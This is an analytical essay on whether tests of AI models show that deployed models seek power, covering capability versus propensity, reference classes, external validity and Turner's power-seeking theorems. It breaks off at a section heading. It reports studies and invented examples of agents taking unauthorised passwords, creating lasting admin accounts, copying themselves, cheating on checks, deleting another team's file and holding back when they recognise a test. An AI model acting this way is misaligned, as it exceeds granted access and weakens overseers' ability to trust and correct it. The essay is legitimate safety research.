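# Whether capability tests show that deployed AI models seek power

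## The question and its terms

AI companies and government institutes test new language models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to gain control of computers. In a simple test, a tester connects the model to a practice network and tells it to take over a particular server. Suppose the model succeeds by finding a program with a known security hole and using the hole to get administrator rights. The following week, a firm uses the same model to match invoices to payments. The model has an ordinary login for the firm's file server, and nobody has asked it to take control of anything.

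Researchers worry that AI models may seek power, which means acting to gain or keep resources, access, influence or freedom from shutdown beyond what the people in charge have granted. The takeover in the test does not meet that definition, because the tester ordered it, but it does show an ability that a power-seeking model would need. The same commands would be power-seeking in the accounts department, and the test does not show whether the model would ever issue them there.

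### How a language model comes to act

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text, so it could describe taking over a server but not do it. Developers make it into an agent by building a scaffold, a program that connects the model to other software. The scaffold combines the user's instructions and any relevant documents and messages into a single input. The model's output contains a command, such as one to open a file or run a script. The scaffold carries out the command through one of the agent's tools and adds the result to the next input. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that leading companies now give agents control of a keyboard and mouse, with which an agent could in principle do whatever a remote worker does.

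An evaluation tests what such a system can do or tends to do. The tester fixes a model and a scaffold, sets a task or a situation, runs it several times and scores each run by a rule. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an average score. Testers also use elicitation, which means prompting, training or equipping the model so that the test brings out a behaviour or the model's best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, uses elicitation when it measures hacking ability. AISI's 2026 *Incident Report* describes a set-up in which an agent works alone over many steps in a simulated network, towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute switches off the filters that developers add to block misuse, so that it can measure the most the model can do.

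Tests of what a model would choose to do often look little like work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young show this with one situation written in two ways. In the questionnaire version, a short prompt states that the model works inside an AI company, that the company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. The prompt then asks whether it will. In the office version, the model receives a jumble of chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a file listing, and a cheerful email in which a colleague mentions that tomorrow's update will bring in a new model. Nobody points out an opportunity or asks a question. An agent would have to piece the situation together before acting.

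### Capability, propensity and prevalence

Consider one particular act by the agent in the accounts department: logging in with an administrator's password that nobody gave it.

An AI agent's capability is what it succeeds in doing when it tries, or when someone makes it try. A tester could measure this by telling the agent to find a password and log in, then counting how often it succeeds (for example, nine times in ten).

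An AI agent's propensity for an act is how likely it is to attempt the act in given circumstances without being told to. Suppose an agent's login expires halfway through a batch of invoices, and the administrator's password is in a shared document. The agent might try the password in one such case out of five, but only once in 100,000 sessions when its own login works. A single figure for "the model's propensity" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the circumstances. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) bases its definitions on this dependence, treating capability as varying with the difficulty of the task and propensity as varying with the incentives.

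Prevalence is how often the behaviour occurs in a stated body of actual use, for example all the sessions that the firm ran last year. It depends on the agent's propensities and also on how often each set of circumstances comes up:

prevalence of attempts = the sum, over all circumstances, of (share of sessions in which they arise × propensity in them)

Suppose one session in 10,000 has both an expired login and a visible password. Those sessions contribute 1/10,000 × 1/5, or 2 attempts per 100,000 sessions. Ordinary sessions, which are nearly all of them, contribute about 1 more. The prevalence is then 3 in 100,000, so a firm that runs a million sessions a year should expect about 30 attempts, of which 27 succeed. These numbers are invented, but in general a high rate in a test can mean few attempts in use if the tested circumstances are rare. A tendency too weak for any ordinary test to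 detect can still matter if the circumstances in which it appears are common.

Each of the three can be present without the next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that may know how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but still refuse to, so it has the capability without the matching propensity. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses shutdown to illustrate both a propensity without the capability and the reverse. One system might try to prevent researchers from shutting it down but fail because it does not know how to reach the relevant commands. Another might competently block a shutdown on request but never do so otherwise. A propensity can also exist with a prevalence of zero. If the firm stops leaving passwords in shared documents and its logins never expire, the agent keeps its one-in-five tendency but has no occasion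 to act on it.

Testers can mistake a gain in capability for a change in propensity. If they count only successful logins, a newer model that tries no more often than the old one but fails less will appear more inclined to seek power. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a 2024 working paper, warns of the same confusion about honesty: a model that grows more knowledgeable will produce more true statements even if its tendency to be honest has not changed. For power-seeking, the remedy is to count all attempts, including clumsy ones.

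The same paper also quotes an earlier guide by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, which describes the difference between capability and propensity as what a model "can" do and what it "wants" to do. "Wants" can mislead because it suggests a motive, while a propensity is only a pattern in behaviour. Researchers can measure how often an agent reaches for the password without settling why it does so, or whether that question has a good answer for a language model. The words "try" and "choose" here describe only behaviour.

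### Two senses of power-seeking

Suppose the agent in the story of the expired login uses the administrator's password to finish the batch of invoices and never uses it again. It has sought power, because it took access that nobody granted, but it did so only to finish a task, so this is task-bound power-seeking. Suppose instead that it uses the password to create a second administrator account, which the invoices did not require and which would keep working after the firm cancelled the agent's own login. If the agent intends the account to outlast the job, the power-seeking is long-term.

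The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar distinction in its primer *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. It separates a model for which undermining human control is "an enduring goal" from one for which it is "a context-dependent strategy". Other definitions cover both. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define power-seeking through instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals share subgoals such as survival and acquiring resources. On that definition, power is a means to a further end, which could be processing a batch of invoices or carrying out a plan that runs for years.

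Whether the firm's agent "seeks power" can therefore depend entirely on which sense is meant. If the agent borrowed the password once and finished its invoices, it sought power in the task-bound sense but, as far as anyone can tell, not in the long-term sense. The two kinds also call for different responses. A firm can respond to task-bound overreach by tightening permissions, writing clearer instructions and making sure that logins do not expire in the middle of a job. An agent with a long-term aim is a harder problem, because it might behave well whenever it expected someone to be watching, and good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety. Task-bound power-seeking can still do harm, since an agent that takes administrator's rights to finish an invoice can wreck the server.

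A log can look the same whether an agent created the second account as a clumsy fix for the expired login or for some long-term aim. To show that the aim was long-term, an investigator would want further signs, such as the agent hiding the account, returning to it for another purpose, or making similar accounts during unrelated jobs.

### What counts as deployed

A deployed model is one that does real work. In the familiar case, members of the public use it through an app or customers build it into their own products. AI companies also use their own models internally to write code and run experiments, sometimes before the public has access. AISI counts this internal use as deployment, and also lists an intermediate case, in which a company gives trusted partners a model it has not released to everyone.

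The distinction matters because the same model can have very different opportunities in each place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the research on AI risks, describes a deployment environment by how critical the systems the model touches are, what access it has to the outside world, and which actions it has permission to take. An agent that can read one folder of invoices scores low on all three, unlike an agent in an AI company's research division that has permission to run code on the machines that train the next model. A finding about either agent is about that model in that setting, and applying it to the other would require an argument.

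Some tests are hard to classify as either laboratory tests or deployment. In the evaluation behind AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had a made-up task but a live internet connection, so their actions could reach real people and organisations, as in deployment. But the agents were doing no work that anyone needed, and they ran with the filters off, in a configuration that the public cannot get. AISI describes the setting as "a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use". That classification seems right for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, since these tests are not instances of it. Still, such a test removes one common doubt about laboratory findings, which is whether the behaviour would have worked on anything real.

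### The steps of the inference

An argument from theory and testing to the conduct of a deployed model passes through five claims:

1. Agents that pursue goals tend, in general, to seek power.
2. This model is able to take steps that would gain it power.
3. In tests that offer a motive and an opportunity, it chooses to take such steps without an instruction to do so.
4. In actual use, it chooses to take them.
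5. In actual use, it does so at some stated rate.

Each step from one claim to the next needs its own support. Applying the general tendency to this model requires showing that the model is similar enough to the agents in the theory and that it has the necessary skills. Moving from what the model can do to what it will choose to do requires evidence about its propensity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that completing a task reveals little about when a system will attempt it or whether the system's deployment permits the harmful consequences.

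Inferring a model's choices in use from its choices in tests requires external validity, the extent to which a result holds for people, systems or settings other than those studied. Uuk and colleagues distinguish this from construct validity and content validity. A test lacks construct validity if it measures something other than the property in its title, for example if the prompt all but orders the agent to use a password and the tester records obedience as power-seeking. It lacks content validity if it covers too little of the property, for example passwords but never money or influence. A test could have both and still have poor external validity if no real office presents an agent with anything like the tested situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young separate two assumptions needed to generalise from tests that only put questions to a bare language model. The first is that its answers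 carry over to an agent with a scaffold and tools, and the second is that behaviour in the situations described carries over to the many others that arise in use.

The five claims do not all depend on one another. Someone with complete and accurate records of a model's use would need no theory or test to establish how often it seeks power. The earlier claims matter mainly when such records are missing, or when people have to decide about a model before they deploy it.

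One well-documented case in actual use would establish the last claim if it means only that the model has sought power at least once. Establishing a rate requires more. Researchers have to define the use they are measuring by specifying the model version, its permissions, the period and the number of sessions. They have to examine all of those sessions or a random sample, because the sessions that users complained about would give far too high a figure. They need a rule, fixed in advance, for what exceeds the access granted, and a record of what access the firm granted. They also need to know what fraction of real cases their detection method catches and how often it raises a false alarm. To show that a model seeks power in the long-term sense, they would also need evidence that the agent's aim outlasted its task.

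The more sessions reviewers check without finding a case, the lower the limit they can put on the true rate. If they check *n* random sessions with a perfect method and find nothing, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 30,000 sessions, that limit is 1 in 10,000. At the invented firm, where the agent makes 3 attempts per 100,000 sessions, or some 30 a year, such a check would still find nothing about 40 per cent of the time. If the method caught only half of all cases, the limit for 30,000 sessions would rise to 1 in 5,000.

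## Reasoning from a general tendency to a particular group

If most adults in a town own a phone, and Anna is an adult in that town, then Anna probably owns a phone. Philosophers call this direct inference. Its general form is "most F are G, this is an F, so this is probably G." An argument about AI with the same form is that most agents with goals seek power, a certain deployed model is an agent with goals, and so the model probably seeks power.

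### Direct inference and reference classes

Direct inference requires a proportion, such as the 95 per cent of adults in the town who own a phone. It also requires that Anna be an ordinary member of that group, as far as anyone knows. If she belongs to a religious community that avoids phones, the 95 per cent figure is still true of the town but is no longer a good estimate of the chance that she owns one.

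The premise that most agents with goals seek power is weak in two respects. Nobody has measured what share of agents with goals seek power. The theorems about power-seeking are about most of the goals an agent could have, but developers do not pick a model's goals at random from all the possible ones.

Another difficulty, known as the reference class problem, is that every case belongs to many classes, and these can have different rates. Suppose a tester gives 70 models a test in which an administrator's password sits in a shared document. Forty of the models had heavy training on long computer tasks, and 30 of those (75 per cent) took the password. Forty had training in asking before they use new access, and 8 of those (20 per cent) took it. Ten models had both kinds of training, so they appear in both counts. A firm then buys a model that the tester has never run, and it has also had both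 kinds of training. Judged by its training on long tasks, it would probably take the password, but judged by its training in asking first, it probably would not, even though both generalisations are true.

The right answer could be below 20 per cent or above 75 per cent. The totals are consistent with none of the ten doubly trained models having taken the password, and also with eight having taken it.

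One remedy is to look only at those ten models. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended a similar approach, using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrow classes tend to have poor statistics. If three of the ten models took the password, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate among models of that kind runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The class can be narrowed further, because the firm's model also has a particular developer, version, scaffold and set of permissions. Eventually the class contains only the case in question, and there are no statistics until the event has happened.

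Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that a version of the problem affects not only frequency accounts of probability but also every other account that says enough to guide anyone's expectations. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that switching to another interpretation of probability does not help, and says the real question is which objective considerations should constrain a person's degree of belief. Hájek suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic. On that view, "how likely is the model to take the password?" has no answer until somebody states the conditions. This is less of a loss for AI models than for people, because a tester can choose the conditions and run the model in them thousands of times, which nobody can do with a person.

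Applying a general tendency to a particular group also assumes that the group is a random sample. If 70 per cent of a country's adults own a car and a pollster picks 1,000 of them at random, close to 700 will own one. The share could be quite different among 1,000 people who live in the same city centre, because they share the parking problems that put people off cars, and surveying more of them would not remove the difference. The million sessions that a firm runs with one model are like the city-centre residents, since the same model is at work in all of them. Suppose 7 in 10 models take a password whenever they can and the other 3 never do. A firm that uses a single model should then expect it to take the password at every opportunity or never. If the firm doesn't know which kind it has bought, 70 per cent is the probability that its model is the kind that takes passwords.

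### From groups to their members

Sometimes researchers have data on every member of a population but see only group averages. Inferring facts about individual members from these averages can go badly wrong, a mistake called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 United States census.

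The census counted 13.2 million foreign-born people aged ten and over, of whom 1.3 million, or 9.9 per cent, were illiterate. Among the native-born, the share was 3.1 per cent. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was +0.118, on a scale from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two things go together. Robinson then correlated the percentage of foreign-born people in each state with the percentage of illiterate people there, a method many social scientists of the time used when they lacked data on individuals. The result was −0.526, or −0.619 when he used the country's nine large census divisions instead of states. Anyone who had only these regional figures and read them as facts about individuals would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

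This happened because immigrants had mostly settled in the North and West, where few native-born people were illiterate, while the South had few immigrants and many illiterate native-born people. As an example, take two invented states where 10 per cent of immigrants are illiterate. In the northern state, immigrants are 30 per cent of the population and 1 per cent of the native-born are illiterate, so overall illiteracy is 3.7 per cent. In the southern state, immigrants are 2 per cent of the population and 8 per cent of the native-born are illiterate, so overall illiteracy is about 8 per cent. The state with more immigrants has less illiteracy, even though immigrants are less literate than the native-born in both states.

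Robinson also stated the general relation between the two kinds of correlation. In a slightly rearranged form it is:

r(groups) = [r(persons) − √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²) × r(within)] ÷ (a × b)

Here r(within) is the average correlation among persons inside the same group, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly each of the two characteristics clusters by group. The regional percentages determine r(groups) but not r(within), so they do not determine r(persons) either. Even when r(groups) and r(persons) have the same sign, they can differ greatly. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 across persons, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions.

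The same thing could happen with AI companies. Suppose the companies whose models score highest on hacking tests also report the most cases of agents exceeding their permissions. Those companies might have more customers, or give their agents longer jobs with more chances to overreach. Within each company, the more skilled model might even overreach less. To find out whether more skilled models overreach more, a researcher would need the figures for each model, along with the amount and kind of use.

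### Traits and single acts

Psychologists spent decades on the related question of whether a person's traits predict what that person will do. Walter Mischel made the sceptical case in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), which reviewed studies comparing measures of personality with behaviour in particular situations. The correlations seldom exceeded about 0.3, and a correlation of that size accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Some of the evidence dated from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Cheating in one setting was a poor guide to dishonesty in another, with correlations averaging around 0.2.

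Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of anything, in the way that a single examination question is a poor measure of a student. He had people's behaviour and feelings recorded over many days, and found that measures which were unstable from one occasion to the next became very stable when he averaged them over many occasions. A standard formula from the theory of testing shows how fast this can happen. If *r* is the correlation between one act and another, then the correlation between two averages of *k* acts each is:

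k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If single acts correlate at *r* = 0.2, averages of ten acts correlate at 0.71 and averages of thirty at 0.88. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, explains that averages correlate more strongly because people are a little more or less assertive than usual from one moment to the next, and these variations tend to cancel out. It adds that someone who calls a friend conscientious usually means to predict how the friend will behave over the long run.

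So Mischel and Epstein could both be right, because they were predicting different things, but they still disagreed in part. In 1979 Mischel accepted that people's behaviour is fairly stable over time, but still held that it is not very consistent across situations. For example, a student who is always punctual for lectures may always hand in essays late. The student's average punctuality over a term of lectures then predicts their punctuality at next term's lectures very well, but predicts their punctuality with essays poorly. The formula for averages only holds if both sets of acts come from the same range of situations.

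Tests of AI models are exposed to this problem because it is so easy to repeat a prompt. Running one prompt a thousand times yields a very precise figure for that prompt, and this precision can be mistaken for knowledge of the model's character. A small change in the situation may change the figure greatly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The experiments measured how often agents cheated, meaning that they got work past an automatic check without doing the task properly. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had an empty record of their teammates' submissions, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent did. A tester who wanted an average that predicts conduct in use would have to sample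 situations in roughly the proportions in which they occur in use.

A good average has limited value when one act can do serious damage. A firm hiring a bookkeeper cares how conscientious the bookkeeper is on average, but if the bookkeeper could empty the company's account in an afternoon, the firm would also want to know how they would behave on their worst day.

### Appointed leaders and real ones

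Researchers have directly tested whether power changes people's conduct. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reported two experiments in which the researchers appointed some participants as leaders and let them divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more power had more followers or more options for dividing the money. Under the selfish options, followers lost 6 units for every 5 the leader gained.

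The first experiment, with 478 participants, found that having more followers and having more options each made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The second, with 240, followed leaders over repeated decisions and measured their personality and testosterone. In a survey weeks before it began, the vast majority of participants thought it fair for a leader to take $100 and leave $70, according to Government Executive (2014), a magazine for American civil servants, so taking $150 and leaving $10 broke a norm they had endorsed. About half of the leaders with little power kept to the norm, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer antisocial decisions at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

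It would be a mistake to conclude that about 81 per cent of a named group of leaders, such as the mayors of a country's fifty largest cities, put themselves first. The 81 per cent comes from one game with one set of payoffs, and the mayors face voters, auditors and newspapers.

The experiment's leaders also differ from mayors in how they gained power. Real leaders may be corrupt because power corrupted them or because corrupt people seek power. Bendahan and colleagues appointed leaders at random to rule out the second explanation and isolate the effect of power itself. But mayors sought their office, and voters chose them. They may be greedier or more public-spirited than the participants, and we cannot tell which from an experiment that removes selection.

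A claim about change is easier to defend. If a law gave these mayors much more discretion over money, with everything else as before, the experiments would be some reason to expect more self-serving decisions, but weak evidence about any one mayor. John Antonakis, one of the researchers, is quoted in Management-Issues' *Power, corruption and testosterone* as saying of corruption that "it depends on the person too". Somebody would have to look at what these fifty mayors had done before calling them corrupt.

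### Carrying a result over from tests to use

The experiment with leaders suggests what a careful transfer from test to use would involve. A researcher can start from the earlier formula for prevalence and use tests to estimate each propensity:

rate in use = sum over contexts of P(act | context) × share of that context in use

Here P(act | context) is the model's propensity to perform the act in that context. Tests can measure this propensity, but the share of use that each context makes up has to come from knowledge of how the model is used.

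*External Validity* (2014), by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, sets out when such a calculation is valid. In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured a treatment's effect in each age group, and somebody wants to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. Weighting each age group's effect by that group's share of New York's population gives the right answer if people of the same age respond alike in the two cities.

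They also showed that weighting by the wrong feature can introduce error. Suppose the trial had recorded people's skill in English instead of their age. If New Yorkers differ in skill only because more of them grew up speaking another language, and skill does not change the treatment's effect, then the Los Angeles average already applies to New York, and reweighting it by skill would make it wrong. Choosing which features to match therefore requires knowledge of causes that the data alone do not provide. A tester who matched test conversations to real ones by length and topic could make this kind of mistake if the model's behavior depends on its permissions.

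The formula requires an AI model to act the same way in a test as in use whenever the context is the same. "Context" has to include everything that affects the act, such as the scaffold, the permissions and any sign that somebody is watching. The tests also have to cover every context that contributes much to the total, because the formula omits situations that nobody thought of. The contexts' shares have to be right too, and they may not stay fixed if agents influence one another. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Each agent that started cheating moved other agents into the context where cheating is common.

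A result may not carry over to a new group if it depended on a condition that nobody noticed. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie give an example from development aid in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers about nutrition and provided extra food, and child malnutrition fell. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect, because in many households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what. The Indian result depended on mothers controlling the food, a condition that nobody had written down because it usually held in Tamil Nadu. The result of a test on an AI agent can likewise depend on a detail of the set-up, such as whether the agent may open any document without approval.

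Showing that a test resembles use in the relevant ways seems to require knowing how the model behaves in use, and somebody who knew that would not need the test. Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). His solution was to compare only those stages of the process where the two settings are likely to differ in a way that would affect the result. This seems at least partly feasible for AI agents. A company can check whether its customers' agents have the same permissions as the test agent, or build its tests from real conversations, without first knowing how often agents misuse their access.

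In an example with invented numbers, testers find that a model tries to copy itself to an outside server in 80 per cent of runs of a staged scenario. Situations of that kind arise in one real conversation in a million. If the model acts in them as it did in the test, and tries this nowhere else, it makes 0.8 attempts per million conversations, or 800 in a billion. The same model can therefore have a high rate in tests and a very low rate in use, and still make hundreds of attempts. The table shows how the number of attempts changes under other assumptions.

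| Assumption | Attempts per billion conversations |
|---|---|
| 80% in the scenario, which arises once in a million conversations; none elsewhere | 800 |
| The same, but the model makes the attempt in only 8% of real cases | 80 |
| The same as the first row, but the scenario arises once in 100,000 conversations | 8,000 |
| The same as the first row, plus one attempt per 100,000 ordinary conversations | about 10,800 |
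| The same as the first row, plus one attempt per 10,000 ordinary conversations | about 100,800 |

Arguments about staged scenarios often concern the 80 per cent figure. The model may have treated the scenario as fiction and would rarely do the same in a real situation, as in the second row. Or it may have recognised the test and held back, so that the true figure is nearer 100 per cent. Neither possibility can matter very much in this example, because the situation arises only 1,000 times, so the number of attempts must lie between 0 and 1,000.

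Ordinary conversations could matter far more, but tests measure them poorly. If a model made one attempt per 100,000 ordinary conversations, a tester who ran 10,000 of them would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no attempts. Yet ordinary conversations would account for more than 90 per cent of the attempts in use. A difference between how a model behaves in tests and in use is also most dangerous in ordinary conversations. If a model made no attempts in ordinary conversations that it recognised as tests, but made one attempt per 10,000 real ones, the testers would estimate a total of 800 attempts when there were about 100,800.

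### How much AI models differ

A general statement about "AI models" also averages over models that can differ enormously. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, scoring each by the share of its runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. At the other end of the range, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

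Someone who knew only the average rate at which AI agents cheat would know very little about any of these models. Knowing the developer helps less than one might expect, because rates vary between models from the same company. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 per cent, and its successor Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent. Figures for individual models are also uncertain, because a narrower class supplies less data. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. This interval separates it from Grok 4.7 but not from several models with closer scores.

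How much models differ depends on the tests and on which models are included. UK AISI measured how often models cheated in its hacking tests, either by leaving the permitted scope or by doing something the rules forbid. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report from July 2026, gives UK AISI's rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ranged only from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent. These rates are probably underestimates, since UK AISI relied on an automatic monitor that may have missed some cases.

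Neither set of figures measures how often models cheat in actual use. Gray Swan's average weights its 25 scenarios equally, but nobody's workload is divided equally among them. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent. A customer whose work always resembled that one scenario would see it cheat every time, while most other customers might never see it cheat.

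The benchmark also measures cheating, which is different from power-seeking. In one case Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent did harm and overstepped its task, but it gained no access, resources or influence. Other forms of cheating may overlap with task-bound power-seeking, such as getting into the scoring program through unauthorized access. The published score combines both kinds of case, so a model that cheats in 62.8 per cent of runs could seek power often or not at all.

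## Theoretical arguments that agents in general seek power

The idea that agents with goals tend to seek power is older than today's language models. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued for instrumental convergence, the thesis that many of the same means are useful for very different goals. For example, a highly intelligent system whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible will calculate more if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it gets more computers. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips will also make more of them under those conditions. Bostrom listed five such means: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

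*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, divides the thesis into two claims. The first is that power would be useful to agents with many different goals, and the second is that such agents will probably pursue it. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction with a bank robbery. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob the bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting that a deployed model will seek power requires the second claim, which is harder to establish.

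### Carlsmith's premises

Joe Carlsmith developed the thesis into a longer argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In Thorstad's summary, Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned agents (roughly, those with goals or behaviour that people did not intend) that still look attractive to deploy. According to the argument, some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, which will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it.

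The two premises about how actual systems would behave, those on alignment and power-seeking, both rely on instrumental convergence. If power helps with nearly every goal, a system with an unintended goal will probably have a use for power. It will also be hard to find a goal that makes a system useful without making power useful to it.

Carlsmith's conclusion holds only if agents pursue power to an extreme degree. Most people want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation states, which seek power without always destroying their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A deployed model can count as seeking power by doing much less, such as taking one password without permission.

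### The theorem about optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the informal argument mathematically. It models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A policy specifies an action for each state. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so a higher γ gives future rewards more weight. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible total discounted reward.

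They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure how much power a state *s* gives an agent, they average over many reward functions *R*:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect under *R*, starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot control that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

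For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting down and staying on. Shutting down leads to an end state, Off. Staying on lets the agent choose between two other end states, A and B. The agent stays permanently in whichever end state it reaches. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A single draw averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. Off therefore has a POWER of 1/2, and the state in which the agent can still choose between A and B has a POWER of 2/3.

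A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so its best policy is to head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the three end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them can be reached only by staying on, so staying on is optimal two times in three. If 99 of 100 end states required staying on, it would be optimal 99 times in 100.

This result requires a patient agent. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state, so it compares the reward of Off with the reward of the state it enters by staying on. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the agent is no more likely to stay on than to turn off.

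### What "most reward functions" means

The theorem covers more than rewards drawn at random. Turner and colleagues define a reward function's orbit as the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. Their claim that most reward functions favour staying on means that in every orbit, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutting down.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can either die to a ghost immediately or survive and end with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. In four of the six, a fruit is worth 10, so the player gets the highest reward by surviving.

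The proof assumes a symmetry, meaning that some states can be swapped in pairs so that everything the agent could do after shutting down matches something it could do after staying on. In the small example, swapping Off with A is enough. Exchanging the rewards for Off and A turns every reward function that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on. No two of them become the same function, so those that favour shutting down cannot be the majority.

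The swap works in many environments because shutdown is usually a single state with no way out. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Even in their theory, the optimal choice is not always the one that gives the agent more power. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a place from which it can reach any of three final states, or take a more direct route that leads to only two of them. The first option gives it more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct route is optimal two times in three, because that is how often the best final state is one of those two.

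### Changing the distribution of rewards

The two-in-three figure in the small example assumed that all three rewards were drawn in the same way. Suppose instead that Off gets a reward between 0 and 1, while A and B get rewards between 0 and 1/2. Half the time, Off's reward is above 1/2, so Off is best. The other half of the time, all three rewards are between 0 and 1/2, and Off is best in a third of those cases. Shutting down is then optimal with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, which exactly reverses the earlier result. The comparison of POWER also reverses, since Off still has 1/2 while the choice between A and B now has 1/3.

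| How the rewards are drawn | Shutting down is optimal | Staying on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| All three between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Off between 0 and 1; A and B between 0 and 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A between 0 and 1; Off and B between 0 and 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| B between 0 and 1; Off and A between 0 and 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

This is consistent with the theorem, which also applies to ways of drawing rewards. The last three rows of the table are an orbit, because they give the same three ranges to different states, and staying on is favoured in two of the three. The theorem counts each row once. But a developer who wanted to make shutdown attractive would aim for the one row where shutting down is favoured, and we would learn nothing about that developer's agent from the other two.

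Adding more end states does not change this result much. If an agent could reach 99 end states by staying on, each with a reward between 0 and 1/2, shutting down would still be optimal slightly more than half the time.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though good ones may be hard to find. They also caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

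### From possible goals to trained models

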